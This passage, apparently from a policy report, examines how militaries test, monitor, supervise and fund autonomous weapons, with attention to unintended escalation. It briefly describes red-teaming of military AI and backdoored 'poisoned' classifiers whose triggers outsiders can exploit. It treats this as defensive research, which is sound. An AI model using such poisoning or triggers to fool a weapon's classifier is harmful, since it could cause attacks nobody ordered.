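### Monitoring for unfamiliar conditions

A runtime monitor can react faster than a person. It receives the same sensor data as the classifier and checks whether the scene resembles those used in training. A common method is to compare the classifier's internal response to the new image with its responses to the training images, and raise an alarm if they differ too much. Desert glare and an unfamiliar vehicle might well trigger the alarm, and a preset rule could then make the drone hold fire until a person had examined the scene.

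The European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025), a white paper by experts from governments, industry and universities, predicts that militaries will rely more on such monitoring because AI makes it harder to check everything before deployment. Enemies also deliberately change the conditions by hiding or disguising what they have. The paper's list of hazards includes a system acting outside its intended scope and causing "unintended engagements or escalation of conflict".

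The monitor is the most promising of the tools available in the eight seconds for preventing a mistaken attack. It could also limit the damage from a flaw shared by a whole fleet, since each drone would hold fire when it met the conditions that trigger the flaw. A rule to hold fire when the scene looks strange could interrupt a flash war between two swarms, though commanders might switch it off for fear of losing.

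The weakness of a monitor that flags unfamiliar conditions is false alarms. Suppose a drone meets 5,000 objects, 50 of them in unfamiliar conditions, and the monitor catches 90% of the unfamiliar cases but also flags 2% of the familiar ones. It will raise 45 correct alarms and 99 false ones. Holding fire at every false alarm would do little harm on a quiet border, but in a war it could get the drone destroyed or the soldiers it protects killed, so its operators would be tempted to make the monitor less sensitive.

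Monitors that flag unfamiliar inputs offer less protection against an enemy who is trying to fool the weapon, because a good disguise may look familiar. They also can't detect political mistakes. For example, they would raise no alarm if a drone correctly identified a launcher on a day when its government badly wanted to avoid shooting.

### Testing before deployment

Test and evaluation could have prevented the attack weeks before it happened. Testers show the system scenes for which they know the right answer and measure its error rate under different conditions. A few days of testing in a desert with various lorries would probably have exposed the problem, and the commander could then have decided not to deploy the drone.

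Finding rare errors takes many trials. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1 in 10,000, testers need about 30,000 independent trials without an error (0.9999^30,000 is about 5%). Those trials also have to resemble real use. Militaries may want to update the software very often, and the European Defence Agency gives the example of changing a model overnight for the next day's mission. Testers could not repeat 30,000 field trials overnight, so they would have to rely on simulations and on checks of what had changed.

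Ordinary trials also lack an intelligent opponent. DARPA's SABER programme aims to build a "red team", a group that attacks a system as an enemy would. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) says that researchers have fooled AI systems mostly in laboratories, with full control of the data and access to the software. Over 24 months, the SABER team will attack AI-enabled ground and air vehicles in battlefield settings. Such equipment is already in service, but DARPA says its operational security risks "remain largely unknown". Military Aerospace's *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported in February that the defence company BAE Systems had won a contract to develop techniques for the programme.

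The European white paper treats some kinds of deception as less urgent, calling painting tanks pink "a very remote concern" while autonomous vehicles still struggle to cross natural terrain without satellite navigation. That may be right for driving, but it would be a poor reason to delay testing a weapon that chooses targets, since a third party that wanted two rivals to fight would look for this sort of trick.

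Explanation methods may be more useful to testers than to operators. Carnegie Mellon University built a tool in DARPA's Explainable AI programme to find "poisoned" classifiers, which someone has secretly trained to give a wrong answer when a certain pattern appears. As of September 2020, a person using the tool did better than automated detectors alone. The researchers also found that an attacker did not need the exact pattern to trigger the wrong answer, so outsiders could exploit a weakness somebody else had planted.

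Some decisions have no right answer to test against, such as whether to treat a burst of gunfire as an attack or a warning. Turek proposes giving the AI and a group of trusted human decision-makers the same scenarios, then measuring how closely the AI's choices match the spread of the humans' choices. This could show whether a weapon was more aggressive than experienced officers, though the benchmark would include any mistake that most of them shared.

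### Arguing that a weapon is safe

Test results alone aren't enough to show whether a weapon is safe enough for a particular job. A structured safety argument, often called a safety case, sets out a claim, the smaller claims it depends on, and the evidence for each. For the drone, the main claim might be that it will attack only missile launchers in the buffer zone. This could depend on three smaller claims: that the classifier rarely mistakes other vehicles for launchers, that the monitor detects unfamiliar scenes, and that the soldier can stop a wrongful attack in eight seconds.

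Writing this down makes gaps easier to find. A reviewer who checked the evidence for the first claim would find that it was gathered in woodland. The evidence for the third might come from a trial in which soldiers knew that a mistake was coming, a warning they wouldn't have at the end of a long shift. In response, the commander could forbid desert patrols or require approval of each attack.

A safety argument only helps if somebody can refuse to approve the weapon. The US military sent Patriot to Iraq even though its friend-or-foe system had performed poorly in exercises. Finding a problem is easier than getting an organisation to act on it, particularly if the people who write the safety argument also want the weapon in service.

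### What investigators can learn afterwards

If every earlier safeguard fails and the drone destroys the lorry, investigators will rely mainly on records. A useful recorder would keep the sensor images, the software version, the targets the software considered and their scores, the commander's limits, every command with its time, and whatever appeared on the soldier's screen. A Pentagon instruction that took effect in September 2026 requires software teams to record the models, versions and important datasets they use to generate or test software (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*). Those records would help to trace a fault, but they would not show what a weapon did.

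Such records can correct what people remember. A crew member on the Vincennes reported that the Iranian airliner was descending, but investigators could establish that it had been climbing because the ship's system had kept accurate data. After the Patriot shootdowns, reviewers often lacked the data to find exact causes. A log of the warnings that a decision-support system showed on each screen could help settle whether staff ignored warnings about old intelligence before the strike on the school at Minab.

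Investigators can also rerun a decision made by software, which they can't do with a human crew's decision. If they have the images and the right version of the network, they can rerun the network on the lorry, remove the cylinder or change the background, and see when the output changes. Heat maps and the other explanation methods are much more useful in an investigation than during an operation, because nobody has to act on them in seconds.

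A drone that destroys itself in the attack usually destroys its onboard records too, unless it has already transmitted them, which jamming may prevent. Drones with no communications equipment, such as some versions of Russia's V2U, can't transmit anything. If the wreckage does survive, the other side may recover it first.

Good records could still shorten the dangerous period after a mistake when even the weapon's owner may not know what happened, as with India's accidental missile launch. With images and logs, the drone's owner might find out within hours that its software had mistaken a water lorry for a launcher. It could then ground every drone running the same network before a second attack made the first look deliberate. The other government might not believe this explanation, since the owner controls the records and could have altered them.

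## How do commanders keep control of autonomous weapons, and when do they lose it?

Commanders exercise most of their control over an autonomous weapon before launch. Afterwards they may be able to watch it and call it back, but only while the radio link works and somebody has time to act.

Suppose two states are fighting a limited border conflict, and one sends 12 armed drones across a river to destroy the artillery shelling its troops. Before the drones take off, several people make decisions, each of which narrows what the drones may do.

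### From political permission to a drone's settings

Ministers first decide whether to use force and how far it may go. In this example, they allow strikes on artillery within 20 kilometres of the river but forbid attacks on air-defence radars, because the other side might see such attacks as the start of an invasion. No one could work out this limit from a drone's camera images, because it depends on what the other government fears.

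Rules of engagement turn political decisions into orders about when forces may fire. Military staff write these rules for people and often use phrases such as "hostile intent". To put such a rule into software, engineers have to replace the phrase with things a sensor can measure, such as speed and heading, which loses some of the meaning. A careful commander might leave that rule out of a drone's instructions and let it attack only certain types of equipment.

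The commander limits the types of target a weapon may attack, and the area and time in which it may operate. The number of objects drones come across grows roughly with the area multiplied by the time. Searching 1,000 square kilometres for six hours instead of 100 square kilometres for two gives them about 30 times as many chances to make a mistake. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 calls for sufficient confidence that a weapon will complete its attacks within the time and area its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must break off the attack or get more input from the operator. An area limit also works only if the weapon can locate itself correctly. False satellite-navigation signals could lead a drone out of its area while its computer still calculated that it was inside.

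An officer may also have to approve particular targets. The drones then need a way to confirm that the approval came from an authorised person, or an enemy who broke into the link could send orders too. The directive calls for anti-tamper mechanisms and cybersecurity, DefenseScoop (2023) reported. In June 2026 the House Armed Services Committee was considering a proposed pilot programme of up to a year to evaluate commercial technology for proving who authorised "consequential actions". The proposal concerns access to computer systems and buildings, but weapons raise the same problem. Authentication can't show whether the person who approved an attack understood it.

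After launch, a supervisor watches the drones and can abort the attack, but only if the abort command reaches them and they obey it. Another proposal in the same package would have the Pentagon's reporting programme also count failure to respond to an operator's disengage command as an AI incident.

Abort commands also need authentication, but it is hard to know how much. If the drones accept any abort command, the enemy can forge one to protect its guns. If they require too much proof, a genuine abort may fail when the communications link is weak. In a crisis, it makes sense to require less proof for stopping than for firing, because a forged abort wastes a mission, while a failed one might widen the conflict.

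The last control is an instruction for what the drones should do if they lose contact. Commanders have to choose it before launch, when they know least about the situation in which the drones will follow it.

### Who answers for the result

A minister who lets a general choose targets and a general who lets a captain launch drones both delegate authority, but they remain responsible for the limits they set and the subordinates they rely on. When a person chooses the target, it is usually easy to tell who is immediately responsible. For example, after his platoon fired on the wrong position in Afghanistan, Ramos told his commander straight away that the decision and the responsibility were his.

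Who is responsible for a mistake depends more on what went wrong with an autonomous weapon than it does with other weapons. If drones hit an ambulance while staying within their limits, the commander who set those limits is the first person to question. If they left their assigned area, the people who built, tested and approved them have more to explain. A supervisor who had time to notice the mistake and did nothing shares the blame, though less if they were watching 12 drones instead of one. Kahn and colleagues add that if official procedures tell staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the senior people responsible for those procedures are at fault.

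A military can settle much of this in advance by naming the people responsible. Sara Jacobs, a Democrat from California, offered the House Armed Services Committee an amendment that would require procedures to identify who is responsible for authorising, supervising and ending the use of force with autonomous or AI-enabled systems. These could be three different people. Naming them would help during a crisis as well as after it, because ministers need to know who can stop the drones if the other government calls to demand an end to the attack.

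### When the drones lose their link

Suppose an officer has approved three particular guns as targets. Ten minutes into the flight, jamming cuts the link to the drones. They could return to base, attack only the three approved guns, or keep searching their area for any artillery.

Returning carries the least risk of escalation, because the commander could have stopped any attack the drones make. But the enemy soon learns that it can stop every attack by jamming the drones, and the soldiers under fire from the guns would have good reason to object to the drones turning back.

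If the drones attack only the approved guns, a human has still chosen the target. The Department of Defense required this restriction in the 2012 version of its directive, which said that semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed craft must not, if they lost contact, select and attack anything that an authorised operator had not already selected. But an approval can go out of date. While the drones are out of contact, refugees may stop beside the guns, or the two governments may agree a ceasefire that the drones would break by following their orders.

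Continuing to search would probably destroy the most artillery and cause the most mistakes. Suppose the drones examine 1,200 objects in total before their batteries run down, with an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of a wrongful attack each time. The chance of at least one wrongful attack is about 70% (1 − 0.999^1,200). If the drones attack only three approved guns, the chance at the same error rate is about 0.3%. These figures are invented, and they understate the risk of the second option because they leave out approvals that have gone out of date, but the gap is so large that even sizeable corrections would not close it.

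The enemy also decides when to start jamming. Jamming protects the guns if jammed drones go home, but makes the drones more dangerous if they start searching for targets. In that case, a third party that wanted a wider war could switch on a jammer when the drones were near something they might mistake for artillery.

A commander can limit these risks by making approvals expire. For example, the drones could be allowed to attack the approved guns for up to ten minutes after their last contact, and then have to return. The right period depends on how quickly the situation could change. Ten minutes might be too long when diplomats are close to a ceasefire, but several hours could be reasonable in an all-out war.

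### Twenty missiles and one supervisor

A working link doesn't help if the supervisor has no time to use it. Suppose a warship's radar detects a missile 30 kilometres away, flying at 300 metres a second, so it will arrive in 100 seconds. A supervisor who needs 20 seconds to judge each contact can judge five in that time. If 20 missiles arrive together, 15 will reach the ship before the supervisor has judged them.

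These assumptions are generous. If the supervisor takes 10 seconds to notice the attack and the ship's own missiles need 25 seconds to reach their targets, only 65 seconds remain, enough for three contacts. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, argue that any prediction of how many drones one operator can control has to include such waiting times, since they could themselves cause the system to fail. Teaching slides from MIT divide the waiting into three parts: the time the operator takes to respond to a new situation, the time a drone waits while the operator deals with others, and the time the operator takes to solve its problem. On the warship, the second of these soon becomes the longest, as the fifth missile waits 80 seconds before the supervisor looks at it.

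Spacing the missiles out helps less than one might expect. If the radar detects a new missile every 10 seconds and the supervisor takes 20 seconds to judge each one, the supervisor falls steadily further behind and finishes judging the ninth just as it hits. With faster missiles, travelling at 900 metres a second, the supervisor has time to judge only one.

The navy could use four supervisors, if they divided the work perfectly. It could allow five seconds per contact, though few people would think that long enough for judgement. Or it could let the ship's weapons fire by themselves while the supervisor looks for contacts that seem wrong. Navies have relied on this last option for decades. A 2012 Department of Defense directive allowed supervised autonomous weapons to defend crewed bases and craft against attacks too urgent or too numerous for people to handle, as long as the weapons did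 not select people as targets.

The supervisor can still help, but only to a limited extent. Suppose one of the 20 contacts is an airliner that the software has labelled as a missile. A supervisor who checks five contacts at random has a 25% chance of reaching it in time. Software could improve those odds by listing the contacts with the least certain labels first. However, if it has given the airliner's wrong label a high confidence score, the airliner will be near the end of the list.

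### Do supervisors catch the mistakes they see?

Reaching the right contact doesn't help if the supervisor then accepts the wrong label. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested how readily people take a machine's advice in a similar task, surveying 9,000 adults split evenly between nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia.

Participants had to say whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds in which they had 10 or 7 seconds for each aircraft and some of its features were hidden. In most rounds they then received a suggestion, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers varied whether the suggestion was right and whether the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing.

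People changed their answer in 23% of the rounds in which they could. When the advice came from an AI, the estimated rate was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with somewhat more, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think a little knowledge makes people overconfident about AI. This suggests that a short introductory course could make an operator more inclined to defer to the machine than no course would.

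The percentages need careful interpretation because they count every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right. Participants also got only 53% of the practice identifications right, barely better than chance, and people that bad at a task are often sensible to take advice. Those who got every practice aircraft right changed their answer after AI advice only 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who got none right.

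The later experiment with West Point cadets measured automation bias more directly. Kahn and colleagues compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from the original survey, using the easier rounds, in which participants could check the answer for themselves. In rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer on that advice 3.9% of the time, compared with 9.0% for the public. In the rounds where the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for differences such as practice scores.

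The cadets were also more selective about whose advice they took. They changed their answers nearly twice as often for an adviser described as well tested as for one that was not, while the matched public hardly distinguished between them. But the cadets rejected correct advice about as often as the public did, in roughly 45% of the rounds with AI advice. The experiment also could not measure what happens when an operator does nothing because the software gives no warning, which may be the more common danger for someone monitoring a screen.

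Applied loosely to the warship, these figures suggest that time matters more than bias. A supervisor who resisted the wrong label as often as the cadets did would catch the mislabelled airliner about 23% of the time (a 25% chance of reaching it, multiplied by a 92% chance of rejecting the label). At the public's rate, the chance would be about 20%. Adding a second supervisor as good as the cadets would double the 23% to about 46%. But with only one or two contacts to judge, training would help more than a second supervisor.

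A real supervisor might do worse than these figures indicate. In both experiments, people gave their own answer before seeing the advice, whereas a ship's display usually shows the software's label from the start. Baker and colleagues' drone-video experiment suggests that people are easier to mislead when they see the label first.

### One person and a hundred vehicles

*Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) answers its question with an emphatic yes. It studied a DARPA programme whose last exercise took place in November 2021 at a mock town on an American army base. One person at a time, wearing a virtual-reality headset, commanded a mixed swarm of small ground vehicles and drones. On the main days, the swarm had 81 to 93 real vehicles and 30 to 125 simulated ones.

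Sensors recorded the commander's heart rate, breathing, posture and voice, and an algorithm used these to estimate workload. It classed the commander as overloaded in only 3.2% of 12,181 estimates. That is impressive, but an average over long shifts is a poor guide to workload in the most demanding minutes, when an attack is most likely to go wrong.

The evidence is limited in other ways too. Only two commanders took part, and both had been on the project team since 2017. The headset couldn't track their eyes, so the researchers had to use a model to estimate visual workload, which is surely a large part of the job.

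The commanders chose tactics, such as surveying a building, but did not approve individual attacks. Software could pick suitable vehicles and give them their instructions. Adams compared this to a quarterback choosing a play and making small adjustments, according to Oregon State University. The "enemies" were printed tags that the vehicles' cameras could read easily. The trial therefore shows that one trained person can direct a large swarm, but it did not test whether that person would notice the swarm attacking the wrong target, such as a school bus.

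Other team members helped the "single human" by managing the vehicles, swapping batteries and watching for safety problems. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes a swarm team, also working towards the DARPA programme's goals, that split command between two people. The commander set objectives and revised the plan but did not directly command the swarm, while a separate operator reported intelligence and recommended tactics. This arrangement is closer to a normal chain of command and gives the commander more time to consider whether the mission should continue.

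Sudden changes in a swarm's size seem to be particularly hard for operators to handle. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, showed 34 people seven-second clips of simulated drones in four colours. One drone vanished partway through, and participants had to say what colour it had been. Adding or removing two drones between clips made little difference to accuracy. But when the number jumped by eight or more, people were less accurate than when the previous clip had shown a swarm of the same size.

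Spotting a missing dot is very different from judging an attack, and Hunt and colleagues note that software could do most such monitoring. They also consider it impractical to set one limit on how many drones a person can manage, because that number varies with the task and the swarm's behaviour. The result is still a warning for the warship's supervisor, whose screen may go from empty to showing 20 missiles in a moment.

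### The link that preserves control is also a weakness

Most of the controls available after launch depend on communications, which a capable enemy will attack. The 2012 directive listed degraded communications, jamming and spoofing among the causes of failure that could lead to unintended attacks, as the Federation of American Scientists reported. The revised version repeats the list (Human Rights Watch, 2023).

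Militaries can make control links harder to jam, or they can build weapons that don't need one. The second option is very attractive to a commander who keeps losing drones to jamming. Some versions of Russia's V2U carry no communications equipment, so they are immune to jamming of the control link and to forged orders. These are real military advantages, but a government that changes its mind after launch can't recall the weapon.

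The main way for commanders to keep some control without a reliable link is to give the weapon permission that expires. For example, a drone could disarm itself if it stopped receiving a coded signal every few minutes. Jamming would then stop the attack instead of leaving an armed drone outside its commanders' control. As with drones that return when jammed, the drawback is that the enemy can defeat the weapon without shooting at it.

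This drawback is easier to accept in a tense peace than in a war. Before the fighting starts, a wasted patrol does little harm compared with what an unwanted attack could do. During a long war, commanders who lose men whenever a mission fails will want the drone that carries on. The danger is that a military designs its weapons for war and then sends them on patrol in the next crisis with the same settings. Commanders would need separate settings for crisis and war, and an order from senior commanders before anyone could switch between them.

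### Where human judgement belongs

People who want a human to approve each attack argue that nobody can judge a situation properly before it arises. Ramos makes this argument about close combat on the ground. A child crouching by a road might be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb, and a figure at a window might be hanging out laundry or getting ready to shoot. Soldiers use context to judge what such people intend, while software compares the image with patterns it has learned. Ramos would welcome AI that combined sensor data and pointed out contradictions, but not AI that decided whether to attack.

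His mistake in Afghanistan complicates the argument, because he had approved that attack himself. Approval does not help much when all the information supports the same wrong conclusion. But his approval did mean that one person had weighed the evidence and could answer for the decision.

The other side holds that people can exercise judgement earlier, when they decide to start an operation and choose its targets. Weapons have long handled some of the later steps themselves. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn point out in an article for the Council on Foreign Relations that American bombs in the Vietnam War steered themselves onto bridges people had chosen. On this view, designers exercise judgement when they decide what a weapon can recognise, testers when they decide whether it works, and commanders when they decide where to use it. The Department of Defense places the duty of care on everyone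 who authorises, directs or operates these weapons.

A decision made well before an attack can be better than one made during it. A commander with an afternoon, a map and a lawyer may decide more wisely whether to allow attacks on warships in an empty stretch of sea than an operator with 20 seconds can decide about one ship. Requiring an operator to approve each target doesn't guarantee that they think about it. Someone who has to approve 20 targets in 100 seconds has five seconds for each, which is too little time to do more than accept the software's list.

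The disagreement is largely about how long a judgement stays valid. A decision about which ships are enemies may hold for hours in an empty sea, but the facts that made an attack acceptable can change in seconds in a city street, which is why Ramos's argument is strongest there.

The risk of escalation complicates control because political permission to attack can expire while the target stays the same. After a ceasefire, the guns across the river look just as they did before, so an operator who approves each attack will see no reason to stop unless someone higher up has passed on the news. To prevent this mistake, working communications from the government to the operator, and from the operator to the drones, matter more than checking the image again.

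Requiring approval for each attack therefore makes most sense where waiting does little harm and an unwanted attack would be serious, as with most strikes on another state's forces early in a crisis. It makes least sense for a ship defending itself against 20 missiles, because waiting could sink the ship and the weapon fires only at what is coming towards it. A group of drones that must cross a jammed border to do its job is the hard case. If the commander can neither approve each attack nor call the drones back, control depends entirely on earlier decisions, so the list of targets should be short, the area small and the permission quick to expire.

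## Is fear of escalation what drives spending on transparency and control?

Better testing, clearer displays and reliable command links could all reduce unintended escalation, but the Pentagon's budget request for 2027 gives little evidence that militaries pay for them for that reason. In the request, officials justify spending on AI and autonomy mainly by speed and military advantage.

### What the Pentagon asked for

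The Trump administration requested $1.45 trillion for the military in fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026. The Department of War's (Department of Defense's) *Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) sets out part of this request, including $53.6 billion for "Drone Dominance" and $46 billion for government-owned AI computing. Both sums depend on Congress passing a separate bill through reconciliation, a procedure that needs only a simple majority in the Senate.

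Less than a third of the drone money, $16.9 billion, would buy uncrewed vehicles. Another $14.4 billion is for defence against enemy drones, $13.5 billion for logistics and $4.3 billion for people and training. The remaining $4.5 billion, about 8% of the total, is for "collaborative autonomy", the software and interfaces that let many machines work together. This category is the closest to command and control, but the department does not separate the cost of an abort command from that of software that assigns drones their tasks.

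The most dramatic figure in the request overstates the growth in drone spending. Funding for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which develops and tests drones, would rise from $225.9 million to $54.6 billion, an increase of 24,070% according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026). But a Pentagon official told Task & Purpose, a military news site, that the request combines all uncrewed efforts for the first time, so part of the increase is a change in accounting. Jay Hurst, the acting comptroller, gave a more useful comparison at the April budget briefing, when he said spending on drones and counter-drone systems would triple.

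The headline totals also overlap. The department's *Overview* (2026) lists $54.0 billion for autonomous and remotely operated systems and $20.6 billion for counter-drone systems, which together already include the $53.6 billion for Drone Dominance. Hurst described $53.6 billion plus $21 billion for counter-drone technology, munitions and advanced aircraft. Both versions add up to $74.6 billion, so they are probably the same money grouped differently.

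Congress may approve far less. The Senate Appropriations Committee put $6.2 billion for drones and counter-drone systems in its regular defence bill, including an extra $3 billion for the autonomous warfare group, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site. House appropriators called the reliance on reconciliation "risky and uncoordinated", but they meant a risk to steady funding, not a risk of war. A smaller budget would not necessarily mean less autonomy. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, has said that without the extra money the department might have to make trade-offs, possibly favouring cheap autonomous weapons over more sophisticated ones, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon May Make 'Tradeoffs' For Low-Cost Autonomous Tech Without Reconciliation Funds*.

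### The reasons officials give

The department puts speed and effectiveness first. It wants AI to "increase the speed and lethality of our forces" and to help it win what it calls the AI arms race. It justifies testing partly by reliability, since real-time evaluation would let it drop AI models that perform badly, but it also says that testing new autonomous systems will "expedite delivery". It gives cooperation with allies as a reason for one large programme, the Golden Dome missile shield, which must work with allied defences.

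The department also hopes to "cultivate greater warfighter confidence" in its AI. More confidence is an improvement only if the AI is reliable enough to justify it, whereas DARPA's Explainable AI programme aimed for "appropriate" trust.

Reasons other than fear of escalation are more prominent outside the budget. The Defense Science Board recommended more operator control of Patriot because of friendly fire. A Senate committee's draft rules for autonomous weapons require, among other things, compliance with the law of armed conflict.

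The department does not mention escalation in its description of the drone and AI requests or in the *Overview*'s passage on applied AI. When Senate appropriators introduce their priorities in the *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, they cite increasingly aligned adversaries, thin stocks of munitions and slow procurement, but not escalation. Some programmes are classified, including $2.4 billion for "AI-enabled deterrence", so documents the public cannot see may mention it.

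The Pentagon says its investments will help prevent the next great war, but it means deterring a deliberate attack, not preventing unintended escalation.

European officials have been more explicit about escalation, at least in writing. The European Defence Agency's white paper on trustworthiness lists it among the hazards of military AI. This shows that experts working with European governments see escalation as one reason to check military AI carefully, but not that any government spent money because of it. The contrast with Washington may also partly reflect the type of document, since budget requests are meant to persuade legislators to pay for weapons and a white paper like this one is expected to list dangers.

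The absence of the word "escalation" is weak evidence about motives. Software that stops a drone from attacking the wrong vehicle can protect civilians, friendly troops and a fragile peace, and an official asking for the money will pick whichever reason is most likely to persuade Congress. Spending patterns are better evidence. If fear of escalation were driving the budget, spending on independent checks should rise along with spending on autonomous weapons.

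### The cut to the testing office

Independent checks are losing money. The Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026), which lists its research and testing budget line by line, gives these figures:

| Budget line | 2026 | 2027 request |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Autonomous Warfare Group | $226 million | $54.6 billion |
| Operational testing office | $336 million | $112 million |
| Test and evaluation technology | $1.67 billion | $3.83 billion |
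| Development of the joint command network | $569 million | $2.11 billion |

The operational testing office judges whether new weapons work under realistic conditions, independently of the people who develop them. Its budget would fall by two-thirds, and its funding for live-fire testing would fall by 90%, from $108 million to $11 million.

The cuts began in May 2025, when Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30. It had recovered to 45 by September. The office's oversight list fell from 265 weapons programmes to 173 in a year, according to *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), a Military Times report on an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's watchdog. Some programmes left the list because they had finished testing or the Pentagon had cancelled them. Still, the remaining staff told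 GAO that they were covering more weapons, often outside their expertise. GAO warned that weapons could reach troops with undocumented faults, but did not identify a case where this had happened.

Fast-track programmes get especially little scrutiny. In February 2026 the office was overseeing 15 of about 110 programmes on one of the Pentagon's quicker routes for buying weapons. In *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), GAO asked whether Congress needs to explicitly require such oversight.

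Hegseth's reasons were speed and cost. He said the office did redundant work and hindered the rapid deployment of weapons, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'*. He also projected savings of $300 million a year. In November 2025 he said, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk."

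The case for testing weapons less so they reach soldiers sooner has some merit, because soldiers can die waiting for a weapon that is still in trials. Less testing makes sense when the worst result of a bad purchase is wasted money. It makes less sense for an autonomous weapon, because a fault that testers miss can later cause an attack nobody ordered.

The office's defenders do not talk much about escalation either. Congress created the office in 1983 after rifles malfunctioned in Vietnam and an anti-aircraft gun failed in trials, according to *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*, a fact sheet from the watchdog group POGO. When the office removed all its public reports from its website in August 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross objected that the reports help get faults fixed before they injure or kill service members, as Terrill (2026) describes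 in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*.

The Pentagon's request for test and evaluation technology, however, is $2.16 billion higher than the 2026 figure, an increase nearly ten times what the testing office would lose. The request covers far more than AI, and it would pay for technology to run tests, not independent people to judge the results. This pattern fits a department that wants to test quickly more than one that is worried about escalation. Senators may want more scrutiny, though. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill would have the testing office check autonomous weapons against adversaries who adapt. The office could therefore end up with more work and a third of the money.

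### Why there is no total for transparency

There is no reliable figure for what the Pentagon spends on making AI understandable. None of its department-wide research budget lines has explainable AI or AI assurance in its title. The closest is "Trusted & Assured Microelectronics", which concerns chips and would fall from $682 million to $208 million. DARPA has requested $5.04 billion, but it divides the money into broad lines such as "Warfighting Performance". One of these presumably funds a project like SABER, which attacks military AI to find its weaknesses.

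Much of the spending would not appear separately even in a more detailed budget. A manufacturer that adds a confidence figure to an operator's screen, or a recorder to a drone, includes the cost in the price of the weapon. Another $58.7 billion of the research request is for classified programmes.

Market research companies publish forecasts for military AI, but these can't fill the gap. The companies have no budget lines to work from either, and they have to decide for themselves what counts as transparency. They also have an interest in describing a large, growing market.

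### Command networks can serve speed or restraint

Command networks are easier to find in the budget. The Pentagon wants $2.11 billion to develop its joint network, which connects sensors, commanders and weapons across the armed services. It also lists $2.3 billion for the Maven decision-support system and a related network that helps coordinate attacks. The two sums may overlap, so adding them could count some money twice.

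Not all of this spending should be counted as spending on restraint. Suppose passing a target from a sensor to a commander and then to a weapon takes 30 minutes, and a network cuts this to three. For the same equipment cost, the commander could use the 27 minutes saved to check the target, or could approve ten targets in the time one used to take.

In the opening attack on Iran, American commanders mostly used the time Maven saved to hit more targets. The same kind of network could carry news of a ceasefire to a drone's operator within seconds. The effect on escalation depends on the orders and time limits that commanders set, which budgets do not show.

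### The Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command, which a four-star officer will lead. It will be the military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'*). Each of the existing eleven is responsible for a region or a type of task. Each armed service will also set up its own component of the new command (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss 'generational change' of Autonomous Warfare Command*).

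The stated purpose of the new four-star command for autonomous warfare is more to acquire autonomous weapons than to control them. Hegseth said it was needed because "the pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it", according to Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026). The command will have some of the powers of an armed service and is meant to spread autonomous and robotic systems throughout the military. Owen West, who runs the Pentagon's office for adopting commercial technology, and Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL, will lead a one-year interim effort called Project Agincourt to prepare for it. The project will bring soldiers, engineers and companies together to develop weapons in short cycles, and move funding decisions closer to front-line units.

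Hegseth wants to test autonomous systems in realistic exercises and, when possible, in combat. Combat rigorously tests whether a drone can survive jamming and hit its target, but it is a poor way to learn whether the drone would hold fire when tensions are high but there is no war.

The new command could still help to limit escalation. A single senior officer could insist that every drone obey the same abort order, or keep separate settings for crisis and war. Hegseth did not give these as reasons for creating the command. In The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities*, the warnings about AI and international rivalry come from outside experts.

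### What fear of escalation can explain

Fear of escalation is plausibly one of several motives for some of the cheaper work, such as studies of trustworthy AI, reviews of new weapons before deployment, and a proposed Senate requirement to record near misses. The large sums have other causes. Hegseth cites Ukraine as proof that drones must adapt quickly, the Pentagon wants to stay ahead of its rivals in AI, and cheap weapons are attractive to a military that has run down its stocks. Most of this spending would probably go ahead even if nobody feared escalation. So would much of the spending on reliability, because, as Horowitz argues, militaries want weapons that work.

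The motive for this spending matters when restraint and effectiveness conflict. Better target recognition serves both, so a military will pay for it even if it doesn't fear escalation. But drones that fly home when jammed, monitors that make drones hold fire, and disclosure to rivals can all put a military at a disadvantage. A military that buys controls because they help it win has little reason to adopt these measures. Legislators who want them will probably have to require them explicitly and give them their own budget line.

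## Why is nuclear command a special case?

Several nuclear-armed governments have publicly promised that a person will make any decision to use nuclear weapons, even though militaries are reluctant to accept limits that could put them at a disadvantage. A government can apologise and ground its drones after a mistaken strike, but nobody can recall a ballistic missile. These promises mostly cover the final decision, whereas AI is more likely to contribute to a nuclear war at an earlier stage.

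### Equipment that serves both kinds of war

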